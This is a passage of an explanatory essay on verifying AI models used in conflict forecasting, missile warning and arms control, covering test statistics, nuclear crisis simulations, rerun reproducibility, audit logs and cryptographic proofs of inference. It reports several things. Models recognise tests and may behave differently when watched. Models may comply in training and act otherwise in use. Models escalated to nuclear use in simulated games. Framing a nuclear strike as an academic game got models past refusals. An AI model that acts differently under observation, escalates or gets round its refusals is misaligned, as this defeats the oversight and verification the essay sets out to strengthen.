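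The Brier score, a standard measure of probability forecasts, has a similar weakness. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Suppose the model gave a 7.4% chance to the months it flagged and 0.1% to the rest, which would make it well calibrated. Its Brier score would be only 5.5% lower than that of a useless forecast that gave every month 0.5%. Researchers should therefore publish the numbers of misses and false alarms alongside any overall score.

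Ten warnings a month, nine of them false, could be acceptable to a diplomat, who needs only a few hours to check each one, but not to an officer watching for nuclear missiles.

### The false missile warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at the US air defence command showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip produced reports of incoming missiles, and American bomber crews started their engines. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system registered sunlight reflected from clouds as five American missile launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles.

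Real attacks are so unlikely that almost any alarm will be false, even from a very good system. Suppose there is a 1 in 100,000 chance of an attack on any given day, and a warning system detects every attack but also gives a false alarm one day in 1,000. Each alarm would have only about a 1% chance of being real. If a second, independent sensor with the same error rate also reported an attack, the chance would rise to about 91%.

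In 1979 and 1980, American officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no attack. An AI model could provide a similar check only if its errors were independent of the first system's. Two models that use the same faulty data could easily make the same mistake.

All three false alarms had causes that a test on recorded launches would probably have missed. Such a test might show that software can tell a missile from a fire, but it would not show what happens when someone loads an exercise into the live system.

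### What 2,995 successes would show

Suppose researchers test a model on 2,995 random cases and it never fails. If its true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.999^2,995, or just under 5%. They could therefore rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or more at 95% confidence, but only for cases like those they tested.

Testing a warning model on sample cases proves less than measuring 88 of the 200 containers in the plutonium store. Inspectors draw their sample from the store they want to judge, but nobody has a complete list of future crises to sample. Researchers can only use past or invented crises, and the next one may be between two countries that have never fought.

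A random sample of past cases would also contain few outbreaks of war. At a rate of 0.5%, 2,995 country-months would include only about 15. A model that caught all 15 could still miss as many as 18% of outbreaks in general. To rule out a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, researchers would need 2,995 outbreaks, which would take more than 260 years to occur at about 11 a year.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume the cases are independent. A war often spreads to neighbouring countries, so a model that misses the first outbreak may miss several. Developers also keep changing their models. ACLED chose an algorithm for CAST that is quick enough to retune every week, so earlier versions made some of the forecasts in its record.

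Outsiders can check at least some of the testing. PRIO (2026) reports that VIEWS's models go through systematic validation and that the production code and validation code are both public.

Some language models also show signs of recognising tests. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said it thought it was being tested. If a model behaves more cautiously when a situation looks like a test, thousands of successes may be weak evidence of how it will behave in use. A formula that receives only eleven numbers doesn't have this problem. For language models, the risk is smaller when the test is to forecast events that have not happened yet, because recognising the test doesn't reveal the answer. It is greater when researchers want to know what a model would advise in a crisis.

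### Models in simulated nuclear crises

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI models could still influence those decisions through the analysis and options they give officials, so researchers have begun to test what the models recommend.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

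At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a rule that simulated accidents turned a lesser nuclear action into the most extreme one. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

The rules probably explain part of the lack of concessions. The side that escalated more in a turn gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game, so a model that made concessions would usually lose territory. Payne finds the result puzzling and somewhat alarming, but interpreting it would require testing the same models under rules that sometimes reward compromise. Payne's code is public, so other researchers could try this.

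GPT-5.2's behaviour also changed with the scenario. It used tactical nuclear weapons in about one in six games without a deadline and in every game with one. The games with deadlines also involved different crises, so time pressure may not explain all of the difference. Testing GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have made it seem much more restrained.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) got very different results with single multiple-choice questions. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, gave about 380,000 answers to questions based on 151 expert-written scenarios. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of answers, but nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. The models often gave different answers when the same question was repeated.

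The gap between 95% of games and 2% of answers is smaller than it looks because each game includes many decisions. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two decisions per turn. If each of those 31 or so decisions had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half the games would include it. The rest of the gap probably comes from the rules, the scenarios, and opponents that also escalated.

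The models' advice also depended on which country they were advising. When Jensen and colleagues put different states into otherwise identical scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. The difference may reflect states' different nuclear doctrines rather than bias. In a small follow-up, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. But a government could reasonably object to a tool that recommended more force to its rival than to itself in the same situation.

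Some of the results may come from the multiple-choice format. In scenarios about arms control agreements, Gemini and GLM, a Chinese model, declined to cooperate in about 70% of answers. When the researchers reran a few of these questions and allowed models to reject the listed options, the models did so in 14 of 24 answers, each time proposing conditional cooperation. The original options, cooperating or refusing, had left out this position, which may be the most common one in real negotiations.

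How researchers present a choice can determine whether a model answers. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game between two invented countries, in which the only nuclear power wins if it launches. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the strike was a move in an academic game. Jensen and colleagues recount that some models recommended a strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English.

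These simulations are good evidence of what a model can recommend under particular rules and wording, and of how easily its advice can change. They would justify keeping a model out of roles where one such recommendation could do serious harm. They do not measure how likely it would be to recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis, where it would have different instructions and information and officials could reject its advice. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues gave human experts the same tasks, so the results also cannot show whether the models were more aggressive than the people they might advise.

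### Scoring advice to mediators

Advice on ending a conflict is easier to test in realistic conditions, because local peacemakers already ask chatbots for it. The Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), an organisation that works on negotiations and political transitions, tested six chatbots on three scenarios from its own work in Mexico, Sudan and Syria. The average score was 37.1 out of 100, up from 26.7 a year earlier, according to IFIT's *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026). ChatGPT scored highest at 47.0, below the pass mark of 50, and only Gemini's score fell from the year before.

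In the first test, described in *AI on the Frontline* (Freeman and Bussemaker, 2025), two five-person teams of IFIT researchers scored every answer on ten dimensions based on established practice in conflict resolution. The scores therefore measure how closely the advice follows what IFIT considers good practice, not whether it would help to end a conflict. IFIT used the same scenarios in both tests and had published the first results in July 2025. Some of the newer models may have seen those results in training, which could account for part of the improvement.

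The instructions also affect the score. IFIT's *Improving AI Conflict Resolution Capacities* (2025) found that adding a few sentences to the prompt reduced the main weaknesses. For that retest, IFIT used free versions of the chatbots, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A foreign ministry that used a stronger model with its own instructions could get much better or worse advice than IFIT did, so it would have to test that combination itself.

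## Rerunning a model and confirming which model ran

A foreign ministry that has tested a chatbot still has to show that the same chatbot wrote the advice it later relied on. A rival government would want to know more. If one state shows another a warning of an attack and says that a particular AI model produced it from last week's troop reports, it is making four claims, and each needs different evidence.

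| Claim | Evidence for it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| This model ran | A fingerprint of its weights and code, and a rerun or proof that links them to the output | The model may be a poor one |
| It had this input | Saved inputs, fixed before any dispute began | The troop reports may be false |
| It gave this output | A rerun that matches, or a cryptographic proof | Another run might have given a different answer |
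| The output was right | Later events, or a separate look at the troops | The model may have been right by luck |

A perfect rerun cannot settle the last claim because it adds no information about the world. A program that answered "no attack" to every question would pass every rerun. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured the same nuclear explosions with separate equipment, so each reading was new evidence about the explosion. A second run of a model, however, starts from the same saved reports as the first and repeats any error in them.

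Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, similarly distinguish checking that a model's outputs "were generated as claimed" from checking that the model has the properties an agreement requires. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that many important properties may remain impossible to verify even if inspectors are sure they have the right model, because the science of testing models is still young.

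### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score, z, for every possible token, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is:

probability of token i = e^(zᵢ/T) / (sum of e^(zⱼ/T) over all tokens j)

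Suppose a model gives "likely" a 60% chance and "unlikely" 40% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.2, the same scores give 88% and 12%. At zero, the software takes the token with the highest score. Another party can repeat a random draw exactly if it has the seed, the number that starts the random number generator.

Even at temperature zero, where there is no random draw, the same question often gets different answers because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

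*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the American AI company Thinking Machines, shows that a model's answers to the same question vary mainly because the server handles different numbers of requests together. The software splits up its sums differently for small and large groups, so the answer to one person's question can depend on how busy the server is with other people's. A common explanation is that the many cores on an AI chip finish in an unpredictable order, but when a chip repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times, the results were identical to the last digit.

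Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B, a Chinese open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, but the model chooses each token based on the text before it, so one different token can change the rest of the answer.

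No answer appeared more than 78 times, so two runs picked at random would match less than 8% of the time. An inspector who required an exact match would therefore usually have accused an honest operator.

The fix was to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the group, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. It also slowed the server. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one. Thinking Machines had put little effort into speed, so the slowdown could probably be reduced. The fix doesn't guarantee the same result on a different type of chip or with another version of the software, so a second party would need to match both.

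Reruns can also differ for reasons other than arithmetic. A company may update a model without changing its name. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists other changes that a customer cannot see, including a smaller model at busy times, less precise weights, a different hidden prompt, less time to reason and a stored answer to a similar question. A model that searches the web or reads a live database also gets different inputs from one day to the next. ACLED and UCDP revise their conflict records, for example, so the same model, run a week later, could legitimately give a different forecast for the same month.

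### How steady models are in a military crisis

In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) gave five models a fictional crisis in the Taiwan Strait and asked what the US president should do. They collected 20 free-text answers at a time and compared every pair with a program that scores differences in meaning. Identical texts score 0, texts reworded with synonyms averaged 0.08, and texts whose meaning was changed averaged 0.37. The researchers took a score of 0.25 or more as a sign of some real difference.

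All five models gave answers that differed in meaning at a temperature of 1, and the OpenAI models still did so at 0.2. At a temperature of zero, rewording the question without changing its meaning produced about as much variation as a temperature of 0.2 did, except in GPT-4, where it produced less. This matters for government use because two officials would rarely word the same question identically.

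The score can make advice look more contradictory than it is. In one pair of GPT-4 answers, which scored 0.73, the first recommended withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more personnel. The second recommended spending $200 million to speed up delivery of automated defences and letting crews use flares and sound cannons. But both recommended going through the United Nations, and a president could follow most of the advice in both answers.

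Multiple-choice answers are easier to compare. For their 2026 nuclear benchmark, Jensen and colleagues used newer models and asked each one every question five times. In the crisis scenarios, models gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of questions, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of questions, the same model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. Answers were much more consistent on whether a state should seek nuclear weapons, with almost all of them being no.

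The reruns were not exact, because the temperature was 1 and the order of the options changed each time. The order probably explains little of the variation in the crisis scenarios, since models chose each of the five positions between 17% and 23% of the time, close to the 20% expected if position made no difference. The 43% figure is also less bad than it sounds, because a model that gave its usual answer 85% of the time would give five matching answers only about 44% of the time.

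Still, a single answer is a poor record of what such a model recommends. If it recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of 20, five runs have a 77% chance of missing this, and it would take 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Setting the temperature to zero would make the answer easier to repeat, but a model that slightly preferred one option would then choose it every time, which would hide how close the other option came. It would be better to run the question many times and report the share of each answer.

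Consistent answers also don't show that a model has good judgement. Jensen and colleagues found that, of the eight models, Gemini was the most consistent in crises and chose nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9% of answers.

### The record a rerun needs

An operator who wants others to be able to repeat a run has to save several things at the time:

- **The weights.** The operator runs the file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. This string works as a fingerprint. Changing a single weight gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. The operator can publish the fingerprint without revealing the weights.
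- **The code.** This includes the version of the software and the type of chip, because both affect rounding.
- **The settings.** These include the temperature, the random seed and any hidden instructions that the operator puts in front of the user's question.
- **The inputs.** The operator must keep the full text of every document and database entry the model received, since a link may lead to something different a month later.
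- **The output.** The log should also keep the time and, if possible, the scores of the leading alternatives, so that a reader can see how close the decision was.

The operator also has to commit to the contents of this log before anyone asks about it, for example by giving the other side a hash of the day's entries every evening. To produce it, the operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. The operator can later show that an entry was among a million in the log by revealing that entry and 20 other hashes, while keeping the other entries secret. Each entry needs random digits added before hashing. Otherwise a rival could guess a short entry such as "no attack expected", hash the guess and see whether it matches.

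A committed log does not stop an operator from choosing among answers before making an entry. Suppose a model gives the answer a government wants 10% of the time. If the government runs the model with 20 different seeds, it has an 88% chance of getting that answer at least once, and it can log only that run. The entry would be genuine, and a rerun with the same seed would confirm it.

Part of the remedy is to let the other side help choose the seed. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that derives the seed from a number the client supplies. But the operator could still run 20 wordings of the question and log only one, so the other side would also need to know that no runs are missing.

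Baker and colleagues suggest estimating a data centre's total computing from measurements such as power use, then comparing it with the amount the log accounts for. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar accounting in chip-hours. Both methods are meant to find large hidden projects. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* provisionally defines large-scale computing as thousands of chips running for months. Asking 20 extra questions would change power use by less than any meter's error. To rule out such questions, the two sides might have to put the warning model on a separate machine that accepts only logged questions.

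### Recomputing a random share of outputs

Once the log is fixed, a second party can pick entries at random and run them again. The arithmetic is the same as for the plutonium store. If a log has 10,000 outputs and the operator has falsified 200 of them, recomputing 149 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false output. The same chance requires recomputing 2,589 outputs if the operator has falsified only ten, and 9,500 if the operator has falsified one.

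Random checks work well for detecting an operator that routinely substitutes another model, but they are likely to miss a single invented warning. If a state relies on a particular warning in a dispute, the other side should recompute that warning even if the random draw did not select it.

To rerun a model, the second party needs the weights, the inputs and the seed. Anyone can get the weights of an open-weight model. When the weights are secret, Scher and Thiergart propose that the two sides rerun part of the work in a data centre that both trust not to leak anything, which they call "a tall order". They also discuss secure areas on the chip that run only code both sides have approved. These could show that the model being tested is the one in use, but they doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

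If both sides use the Thinking Machines fix on identical equipment, they can require an exact match. Otherwise they have to agree on a tolerance. They could run the genuine model many times on each permitted type of chip, with the server both quiet and busy, measure how far its internal numbers vary, and set the tolerance a little wider than that range. They should then check that likely substitutes, such as a smaller model or the same model with lower-precision weights, fall outside the tolerance.

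Song checks random pieces of the calculation rather than comparing final texts, because a tiny rounding difference can change every later word. Each check starts from the inputs the operator recorded for that piece, so rounding errors don't build up from one stage to the next. In calibration runs on five models, none of 1.85 million honestly computed blocks of the main type of calculation failed the check. If the blocks were independent, this puts the false alarm rate below about two in a million at 95% confidence.

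The number of pieces to check depends on how much incorrect computation the two sides will tolerate. If a share σ of the calculation is wrong, k random checks all miss it with probability (1 − σ)^k. With half of the calculation wrong, seven checks would bring the chance of a miss below 1%. Song's main scheme uses 315 checks, in three pools of 105, because the operator's own record determines which pieces are checked. A cheating operator could keep altering the record slightly to get a more favorable selection, and Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts. Catching an operator who falsifies only a tenth of the calculation takes 2,073 checks. If an outsider supplies the random number, 153 checks are enough to catch an operator who falsifies half of it, although to a looser standard.

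Under Song's default setting, an operator could replace just under half the words in every answer and still pass. This is reasonable for Song's purpose of catching companies that save money by running a cheaper model, since that makes nearly the whole calculation wrong. But a government that wanted to falsify a warning might need to change only one word. To catch that, the other side needs an exact rerun or a proof that covers every word.

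### What a cryptographic proof costs

A cryptographic proof lets the other side check an output without seeing the weights or repeating the run. The operator first publishes a commitment to the weights, which works much like a fingerprint. For each output, the operator's computer then turns each step of the calculation into equations and produces a file of responses to random challenges about those equations. If any step were wrong, the file would almost certainly fail the check. As with the marbles in the warhead scheme, the checker can confirm that the equations hold without learning the numbers in them.

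In 2024, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to make one proof for a model with 13 billion weights. Two much faster systems followed in November 2026. One is FlashProve, from Anthropic and academic partners. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports its main figures. Solberg built the other, Sable, and reports that it is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per weight and token, though some of that speedup probably comes from a newer chip.

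| System | Weights in the model | Time to make a proof on one chip | Size of the proof | Are the weights hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 803 seconds | Under 0.2 MB | Yes |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, of which each token uses about 17 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 19 MB | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | No |
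| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion | 450 seconds | 8 MB | Intended, but the mathematical argument is incomplete |

FlashProve still takes about 72 times as much computing as running the model normally, and up to 94 times under the heaviest load tested. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as much computing as its own server. Checking a proof from either system takes only about 20 seconds on an ordinary processor. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token Sable proof at 6.4 cents. At that price, proofs for a warning model that produced one forecast a month for each of 190 countries would cost about $12 a month.

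The time needed to produce a proof is therefore no longer a serious obstacle for slow forecasts from models of this size. For missile warning, a proof that arrives a minute and a half later may be too late, though it could still help to settle afterwards what the model's output was.

Proofs have also become more practical for other claims. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to a whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds and then opens only selected paths through it, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof of a model with 7 billion weights. It saves time by leaving most of the calculation unchecked. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers training instead of answers, and took 131 seconds for 512 tokens on a model with 13 billion weights. Training proofs could eventually support a claim about how a state made its model.

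FlashProve and Sable use equations that need whole numbers, so each replaces the original model with a version that uses only whole numbers and proves what that version computed. At temperature zero, Sable's version of its 32-billion-weight model picks the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time, and FlashProve's does so about 91% to 93% of the time. The loss of quality may still be small, since Sable's versions of two newer models scored within two percentage points of the originals on two standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic. But a government would have to test the whole-number version and use it for its actual warnings, because the proof covers only that version.

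Proofs also differ in what they cover. Solberg, who has an interest in the comparison, notes that a FlashProve proof checks only one token by default, doesn't check random draws, and accepts a truncated reply as a complete one. An operator could therefore cut a reply off before the sentence in which the model qualified its warning. Sable covers the whole reply, including the draws and the point where it stops. However, repeated Sable proofs gradually reveal the weights, and about 20,000 would be enough to leak a secret model.

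The program that checks the proofs needs authentication too, much as a radiation detector does. FlashProve comes with a second, slower checker in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and the two checkers agreed on every test proof. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all match, so someone has to compare them by hand. A rival could do this, since all three are public, or write its own checker. A fault in the program that makes the proofs matters less to the rival, because a sound checker would reject a false proof, but it might leak a secret model's weights and so harm the model's owner.

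Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that proofs of inference could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. These proofs seem well suited to showing which model gave an answer, but they cannot show that an operator has no other model running elsewhere.

### Models that people can read

Many of these measures are unnecessary if the model is simple. The logistic regression that beat GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 at forecasting escalation had only eleven inputs. Its owner could publish the formula on one page, and a rival could recompute any forecast with a calculator. Rounding would hardly matter, and no large file of weights would need protecting. Outsiders can rerun VIEWS's much more complex forecasts with its public code if they have the same version of the data.

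Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University makes a broader case for readable models in *From Black Box to Watchtower* (UNU, May 2026). Marwala argues that officials who act on a score they cannot question are handing over their judgement, and that a model with explicit rules leaves a record that others can check and dispute. Marwala recommends two older methods.

Rough sets sort cases by whether the evidence settles them. Suppose fighting escalated after all ten past months in which deaths were rising and troops were moving to a border. A new month with both signs goes into the "certain" group. If there were also 20 months with rising deaths but no troop movements, and fighting escalated after eight of them, a new month like those goes into a middle group. This shows analysts where the evidence is inconclusive and where to look harder. Fuzzy logic treats vague terms as matters of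 degree. It might score a month with 50 deaths as 0.3 on a scale of "high tension", whereas a strict rule would have to class the month as either high tension or not.

"Certain" here means only that the past records contain no exception. Even if a pattern held in ten cases out of ten, its true rate could be as low as about 74%, at 95% confidence. Marwala also reports no test of how well these methods forecast wars. The argument for the methods is that people can examine them. That is useful even if they are a little less accurate, but a government would want to know how much accuracy it was giving up.

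Marwala proposes a hybrid in which a complex model finds the risks and a readable one explains them. This could be useful, but the readable model can only explain its own output. If both models flag a risk of war, the complex one may have done so for a different reason, perhaps a bad one. An auditor should keep the two outputs separate and closely examine the cases where they disagree.

Rivals can also game rules that they can read. If a government knows that a warning depends on 25 reported deaths, it can try to keep the reported number at 24. Keeping the model secret would make this more difficult, but others would find the model harder to trust.

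A readable rule can still give wrong results if the data is wrong. "Flag any site listed as a military compound" is a clear rule, but it would have flagged the school in Minab every time, because an outdated entry listed the school as a military compound.

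## Agreeing on access and acceptable doubt between rivals

A government would lose very little by publishing a conflict-forecasting formula with eleven inputs. But it would not give a rival the model it uses to detect incoming missiles, because the rival could study the model to learn which attacks it would miss. The two governments might still agree on some form of checking, but they would have to settle what each must reveal and how much doubt each will accept.

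### Whether there is anything to measure

Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, think arms control is not ready for military AI. Their argument starts from the neutron detector that distinguished the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25. Both sides could rely on it because it measured something physical, and trained people could judge the reading by an agreed standard.

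Fujimoto and Benz argue that no measurement of an AI model can show whether it will recommend a nuclear strike in a future crisis. Ordinary tests are not enough, because a model may comply in training so that its developers leave it unchanged, then behave differently in use. Interpretability, the attempt to read a model's internal workings, does not yet yield conclusive evidence that all AI experts would accept, they say. They conclude that no arms control agreement could realistically hold if states used today's models for military decisions.

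Physical measurements can also leave doubt. Experts still cannot tell from the seismic recordings of June 2020 whether China tested a nuclear device. The neutron detector was crude, and it was good enough only because a bad reading led to the canister being opened. For verifying AI, the lack of a similar follow-up step may be a bigger problem than the lack of a precise instrument, because nobody can open a model and find a forbidden object inside.

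The claim that models give no sign of what they will do is wrong for a formula simple enough to work out by hand, but it still seems right for large models. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers who traced how one of their models reached its answers said the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Newer methods may do better, but a treaty would need an explanation of a model's behavior that also holds for prompts nobody has tried. The cryptographic proofs of November 2026 do not provide this, because they cover calculations already made and not what the same weights would do with another input.

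But "all experts" is a stricter standard than arms control has usually met. It might be enough for each side's own specialists to examine the same model and correctly predict its behaviour in new cases.

### What a count of chips can settle

The most detailed reply to this pessimism is to measure the hardware instead of the model. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues argue that chips are easier to control verifiably than data or algorithms because they are physical. Under their scheme, states would install special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres and build a separate data centre that both sides had verified, where programs could check sensitive records without revealing them.

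Harack and colleagues find that states could verify many AI agreements today, but most of these are agreements to share knowledge, chips or other resources. They judge that rules on what data centres compute can't be verified now but could be after about five years of serious effort. They rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after the same five years.

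Baker and colleagues, mostly at the research organisation RAND, describe six largely separate ways to check large-scale computing:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure quantities such as power use
- protected channels for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

If one verification method failed, the others could still catch a violation. But nobody has yet built or stress-tested much of the technology, and Baker and colleagues expect that a state could get around the hardware checks until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, though how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

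Both reports make a good case that states could eventually verify limits on large AI projects, but a warning model can be small. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of text. Training a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take 1,000 current chips about three weeks. A defence ministry could then retrain it on 100,000 reports of troop movements, each 300 tokens long, in about an hour on one chip.

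In that hour, the ministry could train the model to treat a large military exercise as preparation for an attack, or to stop doing so. Neither this job nor the longer one reaches the scale that Baker and colleagues have in mind, thousands of chips for several months, and the ministry could skip the longer one by downloading an open-weight model. Two ministries with identical chips and computing records could therefore have models that give opposite advice.

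Fujimoto and Benz suggest limiting computing power only for military AI, because they hypothesize that computing power tracks risk more closely there than in AI generally. They propose research to test this hypothesis, which seems unlikely to hold for warning models. Baker and colleagues point out that even if a state proved it had trained a model with fewer than a set number of operations, someone would still have to work out whether that made the model safer. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who studied inspection rules from 33 treaties, describe the same difficulty as a shift from checking whether a substance is present to judging whether a capability is dangerous.

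### Why states refuse inspectors

A good measurement is useless if the other side will not allow it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the main obstacle to arms control is a trade-off between transparency and security. Monitoring must reveal enough to expose cheating, but the same access may reveal weaknesses that the monitoring state could exploit in a war.

Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that might monitor it. Leaving out a small discount for the future, a deal without inspectors can hold if

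(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal creates by avoiding an arms race or war, G is what the cheat gains from new weapons, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward the cheat stands to lose multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

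Suppose λ is 10%, S is worth 10, G is worth 60 and k is 1. The temptation is 5, and the deal holds only if τ is at least 44%. If satellites and spies would catch 60% of attempts, the two states need no inspectors. If they would catch only 20%, the arming state has to let inspectors in, which can make attacking it more attractive. Sometimes no level of access reveals enough to satisfy one state without putting the other at too much risk.

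Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in plain view, but not armies or air forces. Inspectors could have checked armies and air forces, but Britain feared they would also see how low its stocks had fallen. In the 1980s, the United States first proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept the same inspections itself. The INF Treaty followed after both sides narrowed the access inspectors would have.

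The third case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections of his palaces and of the office that ran his personal security. Inspectors had good reason to visit that office, because it had also hidden the weapons programmes. But the United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had reportedly used inspection teams to contact plotters. American officials took his resistance as a sign of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without this trade-off. That seems too confident, since it assumes that proof of disarmament would have satisfied Washington. The case does show that a government can easily mistake a rival's fear of spying for evidence of hidden weapons.

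### What a warning model would give away

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies this reasoning to AI using two concepts from Vaynman and fellow political scientist Tristan Volpe. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. Integration is how widely the technology is used across a country's armed forces and economy, and so how much an inspector would see beyond what they came to check.

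A missile silo is easy to recognise, and an inspector who visits one learns little about the rest of the country. A uranium enrichment plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside, but they learn little there about anything except the nuclear industry. Biotechnology is harder to inspect because a fermenter may make beer, vaccines or weapons, and the factory around it is full of unrelated trade secrets. General-purpose AI resembles biotechnology. Data centres are visible and use a lot of power, but a single one may serve both a chatbot and an intelligence agency.

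A missile-warning model doesn't fit neatly into these categories. It is used for one narrow purpose in a few command posts, so it resembles an enrichment plant more than a fermenter. But the little that inspectors would see is among the most sensitive information a nuclear state has.

Suppose a rival obtains the model's weights and runs 10,000 simulated launches through it. Even if the model misses only 1%, which its owner would consider a good score, the rival would have a list of about 100 launches that it does not recognise and could plan an attack using only those. The model's inputs would also show which satellites and radars it depends on, and where their coverage overlaps and ends. An attacker who learned that a full alarm required five missiles might begin by launching four.

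The rival could learn much of this without the weights. Enough well-chosen questions would reveal the secret answer by answer, as they would for a warhead behind an information barrier.

The rival also has a legitimate interest in the model, because a false alarm could lead the owner to fire on the rival. In principle, the owner could reveal evidence about false alarms and keep the misses secret, but the two are hard to separate completely. Showing that the model ignores sunlight on clouds would be fairly safe, since no attacker can make a missile look like sunlight. Showing that it ignores single rockets on the usual path of a satellite launch would be less safe, because an attacker could send the first missile along that path.

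### Separating the signal from the secret

Such an arrangement needs what Daley calls "filterability". The procedure has to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state must be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. A promise from inspectors to ignore what they should not have seen is not enough. The designers would also have to test how much information leaks when someone asks repeated questions or combines the answers with other data. Recent work has measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley calls it conjecture that these results would hold against a determined state.

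Better AI could make agreement harder. Daley's example is an agreement under which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. A series of harmless-looking reports on chip use could show an analyst how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its equipment is, and models built five years later may extract more from the stored reports. An inspected state that expects this will offer less data, which leaves the other side with more doubt. The other side then asks for more access, and the inspected state becomes more worried about spying.

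Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue against attempting AI arms control at all in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They expect that American companies would obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, while the Chinese government would ignore it and use the delay to catch up. They also think verification is almost impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign, and an inspector would find the same inventory either way. They would instead have the United States and its allies deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them. According to their note, Claude 4.7 largely wrote the section that contains the verification argument, and they edited it.

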